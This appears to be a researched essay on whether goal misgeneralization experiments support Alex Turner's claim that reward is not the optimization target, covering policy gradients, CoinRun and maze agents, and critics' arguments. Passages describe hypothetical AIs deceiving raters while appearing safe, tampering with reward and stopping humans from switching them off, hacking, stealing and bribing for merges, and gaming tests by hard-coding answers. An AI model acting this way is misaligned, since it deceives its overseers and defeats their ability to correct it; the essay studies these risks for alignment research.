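# Do goal misgeneralization results support "Reward is not the optimization target"?

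## What Turner's claim says and what would count as evidence for it

Reinforcement learning trains AI systems by trial and error. The system acts, an automated process scores the behaviour with a number (the reward), and a training algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In July 2022 Alex Turner, who works on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their designers intend), published an essay called *Reward is not the optimization target*. Turner argues that reward shapes how a trained system thinks but does not generally become the system's goal.

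Experiments from about the same time seem to support part of Turner's claim, though this reading still needs testing. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) described a video-game agent that learned to reach a coin at the end of each level, but generally ran past the coin once the researchers moved it elsewhere. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) added examples from other kinds of system. People who share Turner's view have cited such results in its support. The results show that training an agent on a reward need not make that reward, or even the outcome it was meant to mark, the agent's goal. But Turner's bolder prediction is about agents that could pursue the reward signal itself, which the game-playing agents had little opportunity to do.

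The word "reward" covers several things in this dispute. Suppose a trainer presses a button each time a robot drops trash into a bin, and every bin in the training building is red. The intended goal is to get trash into bins. Approaching red objects is a possible proxy goal, because it goes along with the intended goal in this building but would not where the bins are other colors. The reward signal is the number that the button press feeds into the training algorithm. A robot could end up pursuing any of these, but Turner's thesis is mainly about the signal.

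### How reward changes a policy

Training adjusts the system's policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes it as π(a | s), the probability of taking action a in situation s. The policy is often a neural network that takes in an observation and outputs probabilities over actions. For the robot, the observation might be a camera image and the actions motor commands. For a language model, the observation is the text so far and the action is the next piece of text.

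Turner's essay concerns a family of training methods known as policy gradients. They share one update rule, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training language models, gives in a form equivalent to this one:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \alpha \, \Psi \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

θ stands for the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and θ_new for their values after training has adjusted them in response to the policy's taking action a in situation s. The step size α is a positive number that the designers choose. The term beginning with ∇ is a direction in which moving the parameters makes action a more likely in situation s. Ψ is a single number for how well things went. The parameters move in that direction if Ψ is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative, and they move more the further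 Ψ is from zero.

Suppose a policy has one parameter, which the logistic function turns into the probability of going right rather than left. The probability starts at 50 per cent, and the policy happens to go right. With a step size of 1, the update rule raises the probability to about 62 per cent if the reward is 1 and about 73 per cent if it is 2. If the reward is 0, the probability doesn't change.

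Policy gradient methods differ in how they compute Ψ. In REINFORCE, the classic version, it is the return (the total reward that followed the action) minus a baseline such as the average return. PPO, which trained the coin-seeking agent, also limits how far one batch of experience can change the policy. Because of the baseline, an action that earned 5 where 7 is usual becomes less likely even though 5 is a positive reward, which is odd if one reads rewards as statements of value. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains that this comparison favours actions that correlate with high return over those that correlate with low return.

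In the formula, the policy takes only s as input, and reward multiplies an update that the training algorithm applies after the action. PPO also trains a value function to predict future reward, but this serves as a baseline for the updates and has no part in choosing actions. A policy could still pursue reward without observing it. People pursue posthumous fame, and a policy that had learned how its scores come about could aim at a high score it never observes. Mikulik's *Utility ≠ Reward* (2019), an earlier essay on the same theme, therefore goes too far in concluding from this separation that the reward function can't be the policy's objective because one cannot pursue something one has no direct access to. Designers can also make reward an input, as in an environment that Shah and colleagues describe, where the agent observes its own past reward. The formula does establish that training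 can bring a policy to high reward while the policy contains no information about reward, so anyone who holds that a policy pursues reward must explain how it acquired that information.

Much writing on reinforcement learning does not distinguish between what reward reinforces during training and what the trained model aims at. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* says that reward "tells the agent what to optimize". *What Broke & Why* (2026), on training language models, describes a model that cannot yet solve its mathematics problems but gets some reward for putting an answer in a box. Its format score rises to the maximum while its accuracy stays near zero, and the stated lesson is that "the model optimizes the thing you measured, not the thing you meant". That lesson predicts behaviour well, but the update rule already explains what happened, because the model could produce boxes and not correct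 answers, so training had only the boxes to reinforce. Turner addressed the separate question of whether such a model aims at a high score.

### The argument of the 2022 essay

Turner argues that reward reinforces the thoughts that led to it. When someone eats pizza with friends and the taste triggers reward, the brain strengthens several such thoughts: that these friends are fun, that the shop is nearby, and that the slice should go in the mouth. It would also strengthen the thought "this will activate my reward circuitry" if the person happened to have it, but reward does not create that thought automatically. Turner describes this process in the essay's best-known phrase, that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent".

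Turner earlier wrote that reward reinforces the computations that came before it. In November 2022 Turner withdrew this as untrue in general and wrote instead that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. The correction matters because the formula contains only the probabilities of actions. The idea that making an action more likely also strengthens trash-seeking thoughts is a hypothesis about what happens inside neural networks, and Turner admits to being unsure of it.

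The case that people worry about is one where the trash-collecting robot becomes clever enough to understand that pressing the button would reinforce whatever it had just done. Even then, it would have no obvious reason to seize the button, because its training has strengthened decisions about trash and none about buttons. It may even have a reason to keep away, since a robot that reinforced itself into caring about the button would stop collecting trash, which it now cares about. Turner thinks that people mostly avoid wireheading (stimulating their own reward system directly) for the same sort of reason. Turner acknowledges, however, that a robot that hit the button by accident early in training would become more likely to hit it again. His answer is to keep the button out of reach until the robot can model what pressing it would do, so the prediction depends on what an agent gets to try.

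Convergence theorems prove that certain algorithms eventually reach the policy with the most reward, but whether this holds for a real agent also depends on how much it explores. Value iteration, for instance, keeps a table with an estimated value for every situation and repeatedly passes those values back to the situations that lead there, until a large reward anywhere affects choices everywhere. Turner remarks that if cocaine on the other side of the world were rewarding enough, the algorithm would have you travel to get it. The proofs require the algorithm to cover all the possibilities, and a real agent that tried every action once would soon destroy itself. An agent that explores little never has the experience that would draw it towards an untried source of reward, which is a good reason not to treat the theorems as proof that trained agents will seek reward. This reason doesn't apply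 when a shortcut to reward is among the things the agent does try.

Turner uses evolution to answer the objection that training, because it keeps whatever scores well, selects for agents that care about scoring well. Evolution selected organisms for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly their success in passing on their genes, but did not produce organisms that aim at fitness. *Utility ≠ Reward* had used the same analogy, observing that gamete donation would be far more popular if people cared about replication directly, and Langosco and colleagues note that people care more about food or love than about the number of their descendants. This one counterexample is enough to refute the rule that selecting for something always yields an agent that pursues it, but it is little evidence of how often the rule fails. Early humans also had no concept of genetic fitness to which evolution could have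 attached a motive, whereas language models, as Turner conceded in 2025, know about reward before reinforcement learning begins.

Turner's more general reply does not depend on evolution. If the robot gets reward exactly when it puts trash into a red bin, then selecting for reward also selects equally for binning trash and for reaching red bins. Policies with any of these aims earn the same reward, so selection cannot favour the one that aims at reward. This holds only if reward matches the task throughout training. If the trainer mistakenly presses the reward button for trash hidden under a rug, and the robot notices, a policy that aims at button presses can earn more reward than one that aims at binning trash.

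Turner accepts that agents can pursue reward. Turner allows that some people value it for its own sake, expects trained agents to have weaker, secondary motives concerning it, and grants that AIXI, a theoretical agent built to maximize reward, does pursue it. A note added in September 2023 restricts the essay to model-free policy gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO, in which the agent does not plan with a learned model of its surroundings. An agent that planned with such a model and ranked imagined futures by predicted reward would be targeting predicted reward by design. The 2022 text also sets aside reinforcement learning that starts from a pretrained language model (one that has already learned from a large body of text), a case Turner had not yet tried to analyse.

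### Three claims and their predecessors

Looking back in 2025, Turner found three claims in the essay:

1. Reward is not the optimization target by definition.
2. In realistic settings, reward functions do not represent goals.
3. Systems trained by reinforcement learning will not primarily optimize the reward signal.

Some people dispute the definitional claim. Turner reports that Yoshua Bengio gave a talk presenting trained policies as reward maximizers by default, though Bengio later seemed to Turner to back away from this. One commenter suspected that they meant different things, with Bengio describing what training searches for and Turner describing what the resulting policy aims at. A single competent agent that pursues something other than reward is enough to settle the point, and goal misgeneralization experiments can provide one.

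Experiments provide much less evidence about whether reward functions represent goals, because that depends on what sort of thing a reward function is. Turner considers it a schedule of reinforcement. Designers who give the robot small rewards for getting near a bin, a practice called reward shaping, do not believe that nearness is good in itself. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy make the milder complaint that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they want as a means. On their view a reward function is a distorted statement of goals, whereas Turner denies that it is best understood as a statement of goals at all, and observing an agent's behaviour will not settle which view is right.

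Before 2022, researchers were already familiar with the gap between what training selects for and what the trained system pursues. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, described how a training algorithm can produce a network that is itself an optimizer, possibly with a different objective. K. Eric Drexler wrote in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that rewards guide training and are not sources of value for the trained agent, and Turner later acknowledged that Drexler had made these points first. Chris van Merwijk, one of Hubinger's co-authors, commented that their paper already contained the basic point of Turner's essay. Turner objected that the paper still called reward an "objective", which van Merwijk considered a matter of terminology. The paper does seem to have made the definitional claim first, but Turner's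 prediction goes further. The paper argued that a trained agent might pursue something other than its reward, while Turner predicted that it probably won't strongly pursue the reward signal.

### The test that the definition implies

Checking that prediction requires a definition of a reward optimizer. *Reward is not the optimization target* defines it as an agent that gets lots of reward and also "reliably makes choices like 'reward but no task completion'" over completing the task without reward. In the pizza story, such an agent would take the reward without the pizza. Because the definition is about choices, an agent could meet it without explicitly representing reward.

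To test Turner's claim, an agent must choose between raising the reward signal without doing the task and doing the task without getting reward. The agent must be able to tell which option brings reward. A robot that has never learned what the reward button does will roll past it, which doesn't show what it would do if it knew. The options must also separate reward from its proxies, because a robot that likes red things will press a red button whether or not it cares about reward. A preference for reward would also have to be reliable. In 2025 Turner proposed that the agent should choose reward more than 70 per cent of the time across varied tasks, after standard training, without having been instructed or deliberately trained to maximize it. He also required the agent to try to influence the signal itself, for instance by changing stored scores or deceiving whatever assigns them. This is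 stricter than the 2022 definition, under which simply preferring reward to the task would be enough.

An observer who saw an AI seize control of its reward button could easily mistake its motive for a desire for reward. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner helped produce the essay, remarked that an AI would probably want control of the button if only to stop others from changing its values. An agent might also seek high scores as a means to some other end. The term "reward-seeking" covers any agent that acts on beliefs about what earns reward, whether it wants reward for its own sake or as a means to something else.

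Goal misgeneralization is a different kind of finding, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for something other than the intended goal. The reward in training was correct, so a faulty reward cannot explain the failure. *Utility ≠ Reward* gives a hypothetical example in which designers reward an agent for reaching the exit of each maze, which is always a red door, and then test it in mazes with blue doors and scattered red objects. If the agent walks into walls, it has lost its skill, but if it heads expertly for the red objects, it has kept its skill and reveals a proxy goal. However, the agent is choosing between doors and red objects, and the maze contains no way to get the reward without reaching the exit.

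## Experiments on game-playing agents

Langosco and colleagues ran tests like the red-door maze on trained agents. In CoinRun, a platform game, the agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The coin gives a reward of 10, and nothing else gives any reward. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall, and reaching it ended the level. The researchers trained the agent with PPO on 100,000 computer-generated levels, so memorizing sequences of moves would not have been enough. They then tested it on levels with the coin in random reachable places. The agent still avoided the obstacles and enemies, but it generally went past the coin to the end of the level.

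A small change to the training levels mostly fixed this. Placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of them made the agent collect it far more often at test, and more randomization helped further. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and found that placing the coin randomly within the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to go after coins anywhere. The reward was the same in all these runs, but they differed in whether training included levels where the agent could run right without getting the coin. This mattered because the updates could favour one behaviour over the other only in such levels.

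In both groups' results, the original agent had at most a weak tendency to seek the coin, but the groups differ slightly on whether it had any. In the replication, the agent scored almost the same when the coin was invisible, which suggests that it only ever hit the coin by accident. Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than a policy that could not see it would have.

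The same researchers trained an agent to steer a mouse to cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. This habit was harder to break than the habit of running right. When the researchers varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner during training, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

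In another maze the reward was a yellow diagonal line, placed at random. In testing, the agent had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, excluding those where the red line blocked the way. This is a failure only if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines rather than yellow things, and the training mazes did not distinguish between those goals.

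The last game rewarded the agent for opening chests, each of which uses up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, while test levels had twice as many keys as chests. At test, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were now useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory in the corner of the screen. Of these results, this one looks most like Turner's picture of reinforcement. Picking up a key never earned reward itself, but it was a step toward earning reward, and the agent learned to collect keys even when they had no further use.

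### What the agents are pursuing

PPO's value function, also called the critic, predicts future reward, and its predictions affect how training updates the policy. The policy might therefore learn to steer towards whatever the critic rates highly, which Langosco and colleagues tested in CoinRun. Across 950 images, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. They then made the end wall permeable. An agent heading for the highest predicted reward would have stopped at the wall, where the estimate peaked. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, still moving right.

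So the policy was pursuing neither the coin nor the critic's prediction of reward. This is not very surprising, because the critic does not choose the actions. The test also narrows down what the agent was doing, since "move right" explains why it passed through the wall but "go to the wall" does not.

It is fair to ask whether "move right" is a goal at all or only a description of behaviour. Langosco and colleagues give a formal criterion, which compares two explanations of a trajectory τ (the record of what the system did). On one explanation an agent is pursuing some reward function R. On the other a "device" d is applying a fixed rule from observations to actions. Each explanation gets a probability, which is an average over the possible reward functions or devices, with a weight w for how plausible each one was beforehand:

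$$P_{\text{agent}}(\tau) = \sum_R w_R \, P(\tau \mid R), \qquad P_{\text{device}}(\tau) = \sum_d w_d \, P(\tau \mid d)$$

Goal misgeneralization occurs when test reward is low and the first probability is on average higher than the second. In a small grid world, the researchers could compute both. Their method classified paths that led efficiently to the goal's old location as an agent's, but not paths that wandered at random until they met a memorized route. However, the researchers had generated these paths by rule to imitate the two kinds of failure, and the calculation quickly becomes intractable in a game like CoinRun. Shah and colleagues use a looser criterion, under which behaviour is consistent with a goal if it performs the corresponding task well. They add that the system need not represent the goal internally or want to pursue it.

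Turner and several collaborators therefore looked inside one of the maze agents. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) report in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* that the network pursues different goals in different contexts. They identified eleven channels (groups of internal values laid out like a map of the maze) that track where the cheese is. When they replaced the values in these channels with values from another maze, the mouse behaved much as before if the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and differently if it was not. According to the online write-up of the same name, changing a single value was often enough to send the mouse towards a chosen spot, though it was harder to steer the mouse to some spots than to others.

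This makes it more plausible that the maze agent has something like a goal inside it, and several context-dependent goals are roughly what one would expect if reward strengthens whatever habits led to it. But a channel that tracks the cheese might only record the cheese's location, which could also be useful to an agent with a different aim. And since the researchers were looking for representations of the cheese, their results are not evidence that the network lacks a representation of reward. A better reason to doubt that it has one is that it would not help the agent in the maze.

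### An agent that observes its own reward

Some of the agents that Shah and colleagues describe have more information. In one grid world, an agent earns reward for apples, loses reward when monsters catch it, and can pick up shields that destroy monsters. The researchers trained it on 25-step episodes, in which monsters are almost always present, and tested it for 200 steps. After destroying the monsters, it kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples, although shields had never earned it reward. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which were long enough to include times without monsters, did not make this mistake.

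Another of their agents kept learning as it acted. It earned reward by chopping trees, which grow back faster when more are left standing. It cut down nearly all of them, earned almost nothing for a long time, and eventually learned to chop sustainably. The low reward corrected the behaviour by changing the policy through further training. An agent that wanted reward and understood how trees grow would have chopped sustainably without this further training.

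The example most relevant to Turner's claim is an agent that receives its past reward as part of its input. It moves around a three-dimensional world with obstacles and five colored spheres, which it must visit in an order that changes between episodes. It is rewarded for each correct visit and penalized for each incorrect one. In training, the world sometimes contained a partner, an expert bot that visited the spheres in the right order and could disappear partway through. The agent learned to follow the partner and remember the order after it had gone. Following the partner was not itself rewarded, though the agent was also trained to predict the partner's position as a side task.

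At test, Shah and colleagues paired the agent with an "anti-expert" that always went to a wrong sphere next. The agent kept following it despite collecting one penalty after another. It scored far worse than an agent that did nothing or moved at random, which would usually have scored 0 or 1. Nobody had designed the setup to produce this failure, since the agent came from earlier work on learning by imitation. Its input contained all the information it needed, and Shah and colleagues point out that the agent could in principle easily have worked out that it was visiting the wrong spheres.

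This is a stronger result than the coin game because it shows that a policy can observe its reward and still not act to increase it. But it doesn't test whether an agent prefers reward to the task, because the only way to earn reward was to visit the spheres in the right order, which was also the task. An agent pursuing the task would have abandoned the anti-expert just as quickly as one pursuing reward, so the agent's failure to do so counts equally against both descriptions.

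The agent may also have had little reason to learn what the reward input meant when a partner was present. The partner was always right during training, so the agent never had to choose between following it and heeding a penalty. Similarly, a person who has only had reliable guides might keep following a bad one for a while, and this would be weak evidence of what the person wants.

### What follows for Turner's claim

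*Reward is not the optimization target* mentions neither set of experiments. Some readers did connect the essay with the problem the experiments illustrate, inner alignment, which is whether a trained system pursues the objective its designers trained it on. Olli Järviniemi's review credited the essay with "a pedagogical advancement regarding the so-called inner alignment problem" and said that its idea and inner alignment have much in common. But a commenter on the essay complained that many people accept that inner alignment failures can happen and still haven't understood the essay's main point. If that is right, someone can accept the experiments' results and still expect agents to maximize reward.

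The experiments show that a policy trained on a reward function need not pursue that function. One could object that the coin agent was maximizing a reasonable extrapolation of its reward, since going right led to the coin on every training level. But an agent can extrapolate in many ways, and if all of them count as maximizing reward, we can't predict what the agent will do from the claim that it maximizes reward.

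Whether the agents would pursue the reward signal is a separate question. The table compares three policies in CoinRun. The last column describes a hypothetical level in which a switch gives reward and the coin no longer does, and it assumes that the reward-seeking policy knows this.

| What the policy pursues | Training: coin at the right end | Test: coin elsewhere | Imaginary level: coin pays 0, switch pays 10 |
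|---|---|---|---|
| Going right | Reaches the coin, earns 10 | Runs to the end, usually earns 0 | Runs to the end, earns 0 |
| Getting the coin | Reaches the coin, earns 10 | Goes to the coin, earns 10 | Takes the coin, earns 0 |
| Getting reward | Reaches the coin, earns 10 | Goes to the coin, earns 10 | Presses the switch, earns 10 |

Agents that aim to go right, get the coin, or get reward all earn 10 in training, so the updates don't favor any of them. Langosco and colleagues' test can distinguish the agent that goes right from the other two, but not those two from each other, because the coin gives reward wherever it is. A reward optimizer is defined by choosing reward over the task when it can't have both, and only the imaginary level offers that choice.

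The coin agent would have been a poor subject for that test anyway. It is a feedforward network (one with no memory) that chooses each action from the pixels of the current frame. Its input does not include its reward, and each level ended when it reached the coin, so it never had to act on the knowledge that it had just been rewarded. It had very little from which to form a concept of reward, let alone a desire for it. Its indifference to reward is therefore weak evidence about systems that do have the concept.

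The results better fit one of Turner's more specific expectations, that before an agent could become a reward optimizer, it would come to pursue something that had accompanied reward in the past. Going right, reaching the corner and collecting keys are all examples. But the coin results were already public in 2021, a year before the essay, so they do not count as a successful prediction. The results are also compatible with the opposing view that an agent will replace such proxies with reward once it is capable enough.

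### How much the examples generalize

Shah and colleagues caution that they deliberately designed many of their examples to show goal misgeneralization, so the examples reveal little about how often it happens in practice. They describe the videos of their coin agent as cherry-picked. Their framework also doesn't predict which goal an agent will learn. It specifies only that training permits more than one, and that the outcome depends on inductive bias (the tendency of a network and its training algorithm to favor some solutions over others). Langosco and colleagues expect agents to pick up proxies that are easier to learn than the intended goal, because they rely on simpler features or provide more frequent feedback, but leave identifying those proxies to future work.

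Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove that training can permit a policy that pursues a proxy goal if too few training levels distinguish the proxy from the true goal. A level is distinguishing if a policy can do as well as possible by the proxy goal and still fall more than C short of the best possible return under the true goal, where returns run from 0 to 1. Suppose that training may stop at any policy whose average return is within ε of the best. If the share of distinguishing levels in training is at most ε, training may stop at a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly after deployment and falls more than βC short under the true goal, where β is the share of distinguishing levels after deployment.

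Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 1 per cent of training mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 1 in each of those mazes and nothing in the rest, so its average loss is at most 0.01. If training can end with any policy that averages within 0.02 of the best, it can produce this mouse. If the cheese is then elsewhere in 90 per cent of mazes after deployment, and the mouse loses more than 0.5 in each of them, its average loss is more than 0.45.

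The paper also proves that a different training objective avoids the problem. Under this objective, an adversary keeps choosing the levels where the policy falls furthest short of the best possible return. It therefore selects mazes where the cheese is away from the corner, even if they were rare. In the paper's experiments, methods based on this idea misgeneralized less than standard training did, but sometimes still failed. The guarantee assumes that designers can train on the distinguishing levels and that the reward is correct there.

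The theorem about standard training establishes a possibility and explicitly does not model inductive bias. In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2 per cent of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour, so rare counterexamples can sometimes produce most of the improvement.

The same arithmetic applies to Turner's question if opportunities to tamper with the reward signal are treated as the rare levels. A policy that always does the task and never tampers loses little reward on average if such opportunities are rare, so training could well stop there. This is consistent with the agents that Turner expects, but equally consistent with agents that would tamper given the chance, since these earn at least as much reward.

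Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical agent of this second sort. In their story, a company trains an AI system to write changes to software. Human programmers compare the proposed changes and merge the good ones, and the company uses the comparisons to train a model that supplies the reward. The system becomes very useful, but the goal it has learned is to get humans to click "merge". For a long time, the best way to do this is to write good software. Once the system understands its situation well enough, it hacks into other computers to run copies of itself, steals billions of dollars, and bribes people to merge whatever it submits.

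Its authors consider the story quite implausible as written, and it is not evidence about what real systems will do. But it undermines the inference from the game experiments that an agent which misgeneralizes will end up with some harmless habit like running right. The reward signal comes from the trained model, but the click is much closer to that signal than to the useful code the company wanted. A system like this would be a clear case of goal misgeneralization, but its overseers would find it hard in practice to distinguish from one that was after reward.

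## The argument that capable agents will come to pursue reward

Several of Turner's critics expect capable agents to pursue the reward signal, regardless of what simpler agents do in games. An agent that runs past a coin misses out on reward, so further training can correct the mistake. Their arguments are about which goals will remain once training has corrected most such mistakes.

### Training favours whatever scores best

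Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made the most direct version of the case in a comment on Turner's essay. It has three premises:

1. Training strengthens the ways of choosing actions that earn the most reward.
2. A system with a sophisticated understanding of the world can predict which actions will earn reward.
3. Reward and the task come apart in places, because a perfect reward process would take extraordinary pains to build.

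If so, a system that does whatever it expects to be rewarded for will outscore one that does the task, and Christiano usually expects training to favour the reward-seeking system over time.

In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), Ajeya Cotra imagines a company that uses human feedback on many kinds of task to train a model called Alex. Alex comes to understand how its own training works. Its raters make systematic errors, so they sometimes rate deceit above honesty. Alex works out when they will do this and exploits it, while always taking care to look safe. Cotra calls this "playing the training game". She leaves open whether Alex wants reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. Her argument therefore supports the claim that capable agents will seek reward, but an agent could behave as Alex does without being a reward optimizer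 in Turner's sense.

Turner replied that training builds on what a network already computes, so if an agent never thinks about reward, training has no such thoughts to strengthen. Christiano asked how the language model GPT-3 came to deal with the meanings of words, since it presumably did not start out doing so. Turner answered that if an agent in a maze earns reward for going right when the exit is there, but not when a wall is in the way, it has to tell exits from walls, so training will develop that ability. The agent has no similar need, he argued, to represent the place in computer memory where its reward is stored.

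That answer is convincing for mazes, where the layout determines the reward, but much weaker for Alex. If raters prefer confident answers to correct ones, facts about the raters help to predict reward, as the walls do in a maze. Small errors of this kind may affect almost every task, so training could start to push an agent towards pursuing reward even if it never finds a hidden reward button. On the other hand, the agent might learn only to sound confident, a habit that, like running right, requires no concept of reward.

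Turner also developed his point that a robot might avoid its reward button to protect its goals. Suppose training has rewarded an agent with 1 point for each raspberry, and a new maze contains a blueberry worth 100 points. An agent that understands its training might stay out of the maze, because getting the blueberry would turn it into an agent that seeks blueberries. Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, compared this to avoiding addictive drugs. One commenter objected that an agent able to foresee the update could also foresee the 100 points and would try to get them. But this objection assumes that the agent already cares about points, which is what the critics have to show.

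Hubinger and colleagues' work on learned optimization seems to imply the opposite behaviour, which is a more serious difficulty. In their account, an agent that wants raspberries would get the blueberry so that training would not change its goal. Byrnes suggested that each prediction holds for a different kind of training. Getting a high score protects the agent's goal if updates come at the end of an episode and strengthen whatever policy scored well, while avoiding the blueberry protects it if updates adjust particular desires as the agent acts.

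The first kind is closer to the policy gradient methods that Turner's essay covers. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes how it could lead to agents with undesirable goals that behave well because they expect penalties otherwise. The high reward they earn then reinforces those goals. Such an agent would not be a reward optimizer, so Turner's prediction would still hold, but the agent would be hard to distinguish from a reward optimizer during training.

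### Reward never comes apart from itself

Goal misgeneralization can also be the starting point for an argument against Turner. A proxy goal survives training only while it correlates with reward. A wider range of training situations will include more in which a given proxy diverges from reward, and updates in those situations will weaken the proxy. The goal of getting reward can't diverge from reward, so broad training may leave it as one of the few remaining candidates.

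Carlsmith (2023) makes this argument about curiosity in *Scheming AIs*. Developers can train curiosity out of a model by putting it in situations where following its curiosity earns little reward. Carlsmith agrees with Turner that the structure of training does not settle whether a model will seek reward, but finds it natural to give special weight to the hypothesis that it will seek something close to reward.

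On this argument, the coin results suggest that training can correct other goals but leaves reward-seeking in place. Moving the coin in 2 per cent of training levels mostly removed the agent's tendency to run right. It would not have changed a reward-seeking agent, which would have gone to the coin in those levels and earned 10. The researchers also could not have designed a level to penalize reward-seeking itself, because an agent that understood the penalty would stop whatever behaviour was penalized and keep its goal. Similarly, Shah and colleagues' agent followed a bad guide, and training it with some unreliable guides would probably have helped, but perhaps by teaching it to pay attention to its penalties.

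Turner's point about the red bins also applies here. If the reward function is accurate, an agent that aims to complete the task gets as much reward as one that aims for reward, no matter how broad the training is. The correlation argument therefore works only if the reward function is inaccurate.

Suppose a model attempts 1,000 programming problems, of which 20 have faulty tests that only a wrong answer passes. A model that solves every problem correctly scores 980. A reward-seeking model that can spot the faulty tests writes whatever passes and scores 1,000, so the updates favour it on those 20 problems. This may not be enough to eliminate the first model, because training can stop short of the best possible score. A model can also gain the other 20 points without pursuing reward. If all the faulty tests have the same fault, it can learn to solve problems correctly with one exception. If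 each has a different fault, it needs 20 exceptions, and none of them will help with the next faulty test. Reward-seeking therefore has the biggest advantage when graders make many mistakes that are too varied to learn as separate exceptions.

### Agents that plan

Seth Herd, who has studied human decision-making as a cognitive neuroscientist, argues that capable agents will aim at reward, and that the smarter they are, the more accurately they will do it. His reason is that they will plan with a model of the world, and that planners of the relevant kind choose the action with the highest predicted sum of future rewards. The Go-playing program AlphaGo is a simple case. It simulates continuations of the game and favours moves with a high estimated chance of winning, and its reward function rewards winning. Herd thinks Turner's claim holds for some AI systems but probably not for the ones whose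 safety should worry people most.

Turner's essay excludes planners of this kind, so the argument threatens his claim only if future systems are such planners. They might not be, because a planner can also rank possible futures by learned values, which may differ from predicted reward. People plan, yet they usually say they would refuse to enter a machine that gave them a simulated life of maximally rewarding experiences. According to Herd, people do optimize for reward, but badly, because the thought of leaving their families is so vivid that it outweighs the pleasures on offer. That may be right, but this kind of explanation seems able to fit almost any human choice.

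*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, describes an extreme case in which an AI could tamper with its own reward to get the maximum at every moment, forever. Humans might switch it off or undo the tampering, so its best policy includes stopping them, and deceiving them until it can. This is plausible as the best policy for an agent that maximizes reward over all time, but training might not find that policy. Carlsmith adds that training directly pressures a model to do well only over a limited period, which he calls the episode. He thinks people move too quickly from a model that wants reward within the episode to one that wants reward over all time. A model that wants reward only within the episode could still be dangerous, since it might seize control of its reward if it could do so before the episode ended.

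The writer Gwern Branwen argues that Turner's claim fails even for the methods it covers, because a policy gradient method can produce a policy that itself learns from reward. For example, if the left of two levers gives a reward of 1 and the right gives 0, a simple network with no input, trained with REINFORCE, learns to pull the left lever. It keeps pulling that lever even if the rewards are swapped after training. But designers could use the same method to train a network that has memory and sees its past rewards, and swap the rewards from time to time during training. If the rewards are swapped again after training, this network pulls the wrong lever a few times and then switches, although its parameters are fixed.

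The number of wrong pulls depends on the strength of the evidence. Suppose the better lever gives a reward 80 per cent of the time and the worse one 20 per cent, and there is a 1 per cent chance that they have just swapped. The old lever is four times as likely to give nothing if they have swapped as if they haven't. Three failures in a row therefore raise the probability of a swap from 1 per cent to about 39 per cent. A fourth raises it to about 72 per cent, and the other lever is then more likely to give a reward.

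In training, the agent that followed the bad guide could ignore its past reward and still do well, but with the levers, past reward is the only clue to which lever will give reward next. Branwen's example shows that policy gradient training can produce a policy that tracks reward and acts to get more of it. It does not show that the policy is a reward optimizer by Turner's definition, because pulling the lever that gives reward is also the task.

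Commenters also disagree about whether Turner's argument covers language models. Developers commonly train these models with policy gradient methods, which would mean that it does. Herd accepts this but expects developers to turn the models into agents with explicit goals, while another commenter considers them planners of a sort even before reinforcement learning. The levers suggest that the name of the training method does little to settle this, since the policy it produces can work differently from the method.

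### Models that already know about reward

In 2025, Turner acknowledged that one of his 2022 arguments fails for language models. He had argued that reward would probably become a system's main goal only if the system started pursuing it early in reinforcement learning, when it could hardly do so because it would not yet know about reward. People seem to fit this pattern, since they value their friends long before they learn that the brain has a reward system.

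A language model, however, has already read about reward during pretraining, so it may think about reward from the start of reinforcement learning. If thinking about reward leads to actions that score well, training can strengthen that thinking, a possibility Turner himself allowed for in his pizza story.

Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, for three reasons:

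- Models may learn from pretraining text that smart AI systems are always trying to get reward, come to see themselves as smart AI systems, and behave accordingly.
- Getting models to adopt the priorities that developers choose seems much easier than he had thought, and developers could choose reward.
- Reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about reward that pretraining has already supplied.

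The point about developers' choices concerns whether someone could deliberately build a reward optimizer. Turner still predicts that reinforcement learning will not produce one spontaneously. He also stands by the essay's definitional claim and its claim about reward functions. He calls it specification gaming when a model writes a test's expected answers into its code instead of solving the problem, and this can happen without the model having the score as its goal.

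If a reward optimizer did appear, Turner would also want to know whether reinforcement learning had created the motive or the model was imitating text about AI from its training data. One test would be to try to reproduce the result with a model trained on no text about AI.

A model that has the concept of reward will not necessarily pursue it. Pretraining also gives a model the concepts of helping users, following instructions and passing tests, and reinforcement learning could strengthen any of these. To explain why a model would pursue reward instead, a critic still needs something like the argument from imperfect graders.

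### Different motives behind the same scores

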